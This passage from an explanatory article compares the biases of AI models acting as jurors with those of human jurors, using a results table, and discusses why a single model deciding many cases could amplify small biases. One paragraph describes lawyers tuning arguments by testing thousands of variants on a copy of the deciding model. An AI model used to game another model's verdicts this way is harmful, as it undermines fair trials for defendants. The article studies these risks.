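| Compared with people | Bias in the models | Basis of the comparison |
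|---|---|---|
| Shared | Harsher on White defendants accused of sexual assault | Same transcript, three models from 2024 |
| Shared | Harsher when there are several accusers | Same transcript, three models from 2024 |
| Shared | Often harsher after the defendant speaks | Same 25 invented cases, 12 people |
| Shared | Shorter sentences for women, longer ones for rural defendants | Earlier studies of Chinese courts |
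| Reduced | Less influenced by sympathy (GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro) | Same appeal, 31 judges |
| Reduced | Less influenced by an expert's university | Different cases and a different study |
| Enlarged | Higher moral ratings for victims | Adapted case, about ten runs per model |
| Enlarged | More convictions when the report came sooner | Same transcript, three models from 2024 |
| Reversed | Harsher on a sympathetic defendant (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Same appeal, one of two settings |

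The biases that AI and human jurors share have the best support, partly because they appear in several models and partly because models learn from text that people wrote. The only bias that ran in the opposite direction disappeared when the researchers changed the temperature setting, so it may be chance. The table omits the influence of a better advocate because nobody has measured it in people on the same cases.

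The same bias can also vary between models. Llama 4 Scout shared the judges' sympathy for the defendant, and defendants' statements made Gemini 3 Flash milder on average but Claude Opus 4.6 harsher. To know how its AI juror would behave, a court would have to test that particular model with the instructions it planned to use.

### One model in every courtroom

Even a small bias can do a lot of harm if the same model decides every case. Suppose half of all human jurors are 10 percentage points more likely to convict a dentist than a landscaper, and the other half are 10 points less likely. Each bias can be unjust to a particular defendant, but the biases cancel out over many trials, so dentists as a group are no worse off. If one model with a 2-point bias against dentists judged 10,000 of them, it would convict about 200 more than if they were landscapers.

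People's biases don't always cancel out. If human jurors were also biased against dentists by 2 points on average, they would convict just as many extra dentists. But using a single model removes the variation between jurors. On a human jury, the other eleven can resist one prejudiced juror, and a retrial brings in new people. Twelve copies of a model would probably share the bias, and so would the copies at a retrial.

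Consistent ratings can also turn a small bias into many more convictions. If an irrelevant feature raised every guilt rating by 5 points, then with the averages and thresholds from the sexual assault case, people's conviction rate would rise from 49 to about 56 percent and the models' from 21 to about 34 percent. The models' ratings are closer together, so the same increase pushes more of them over the threshold.

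Lawyers who knew which model would decide a case could make the problem worse by testing thousands of versions of an argument on a copy of that model and using the one that won most often. Lawyers can manipulate human jurors too, but they can't test their arguments on the actual jury beforehand.

A single model has the advantage that anyone with access can test it for bias. Before accepting an AI juror's verdict, a court could have it decide the same case twice, once with a Black defendant and once with a White one, and send the case to people if the verdict changed. Human jurors can't be tested this way because they would remember the first trial. The test would catch only the biases somebody thought to look for, and it would miss a bias too small to change the verdict in that case.
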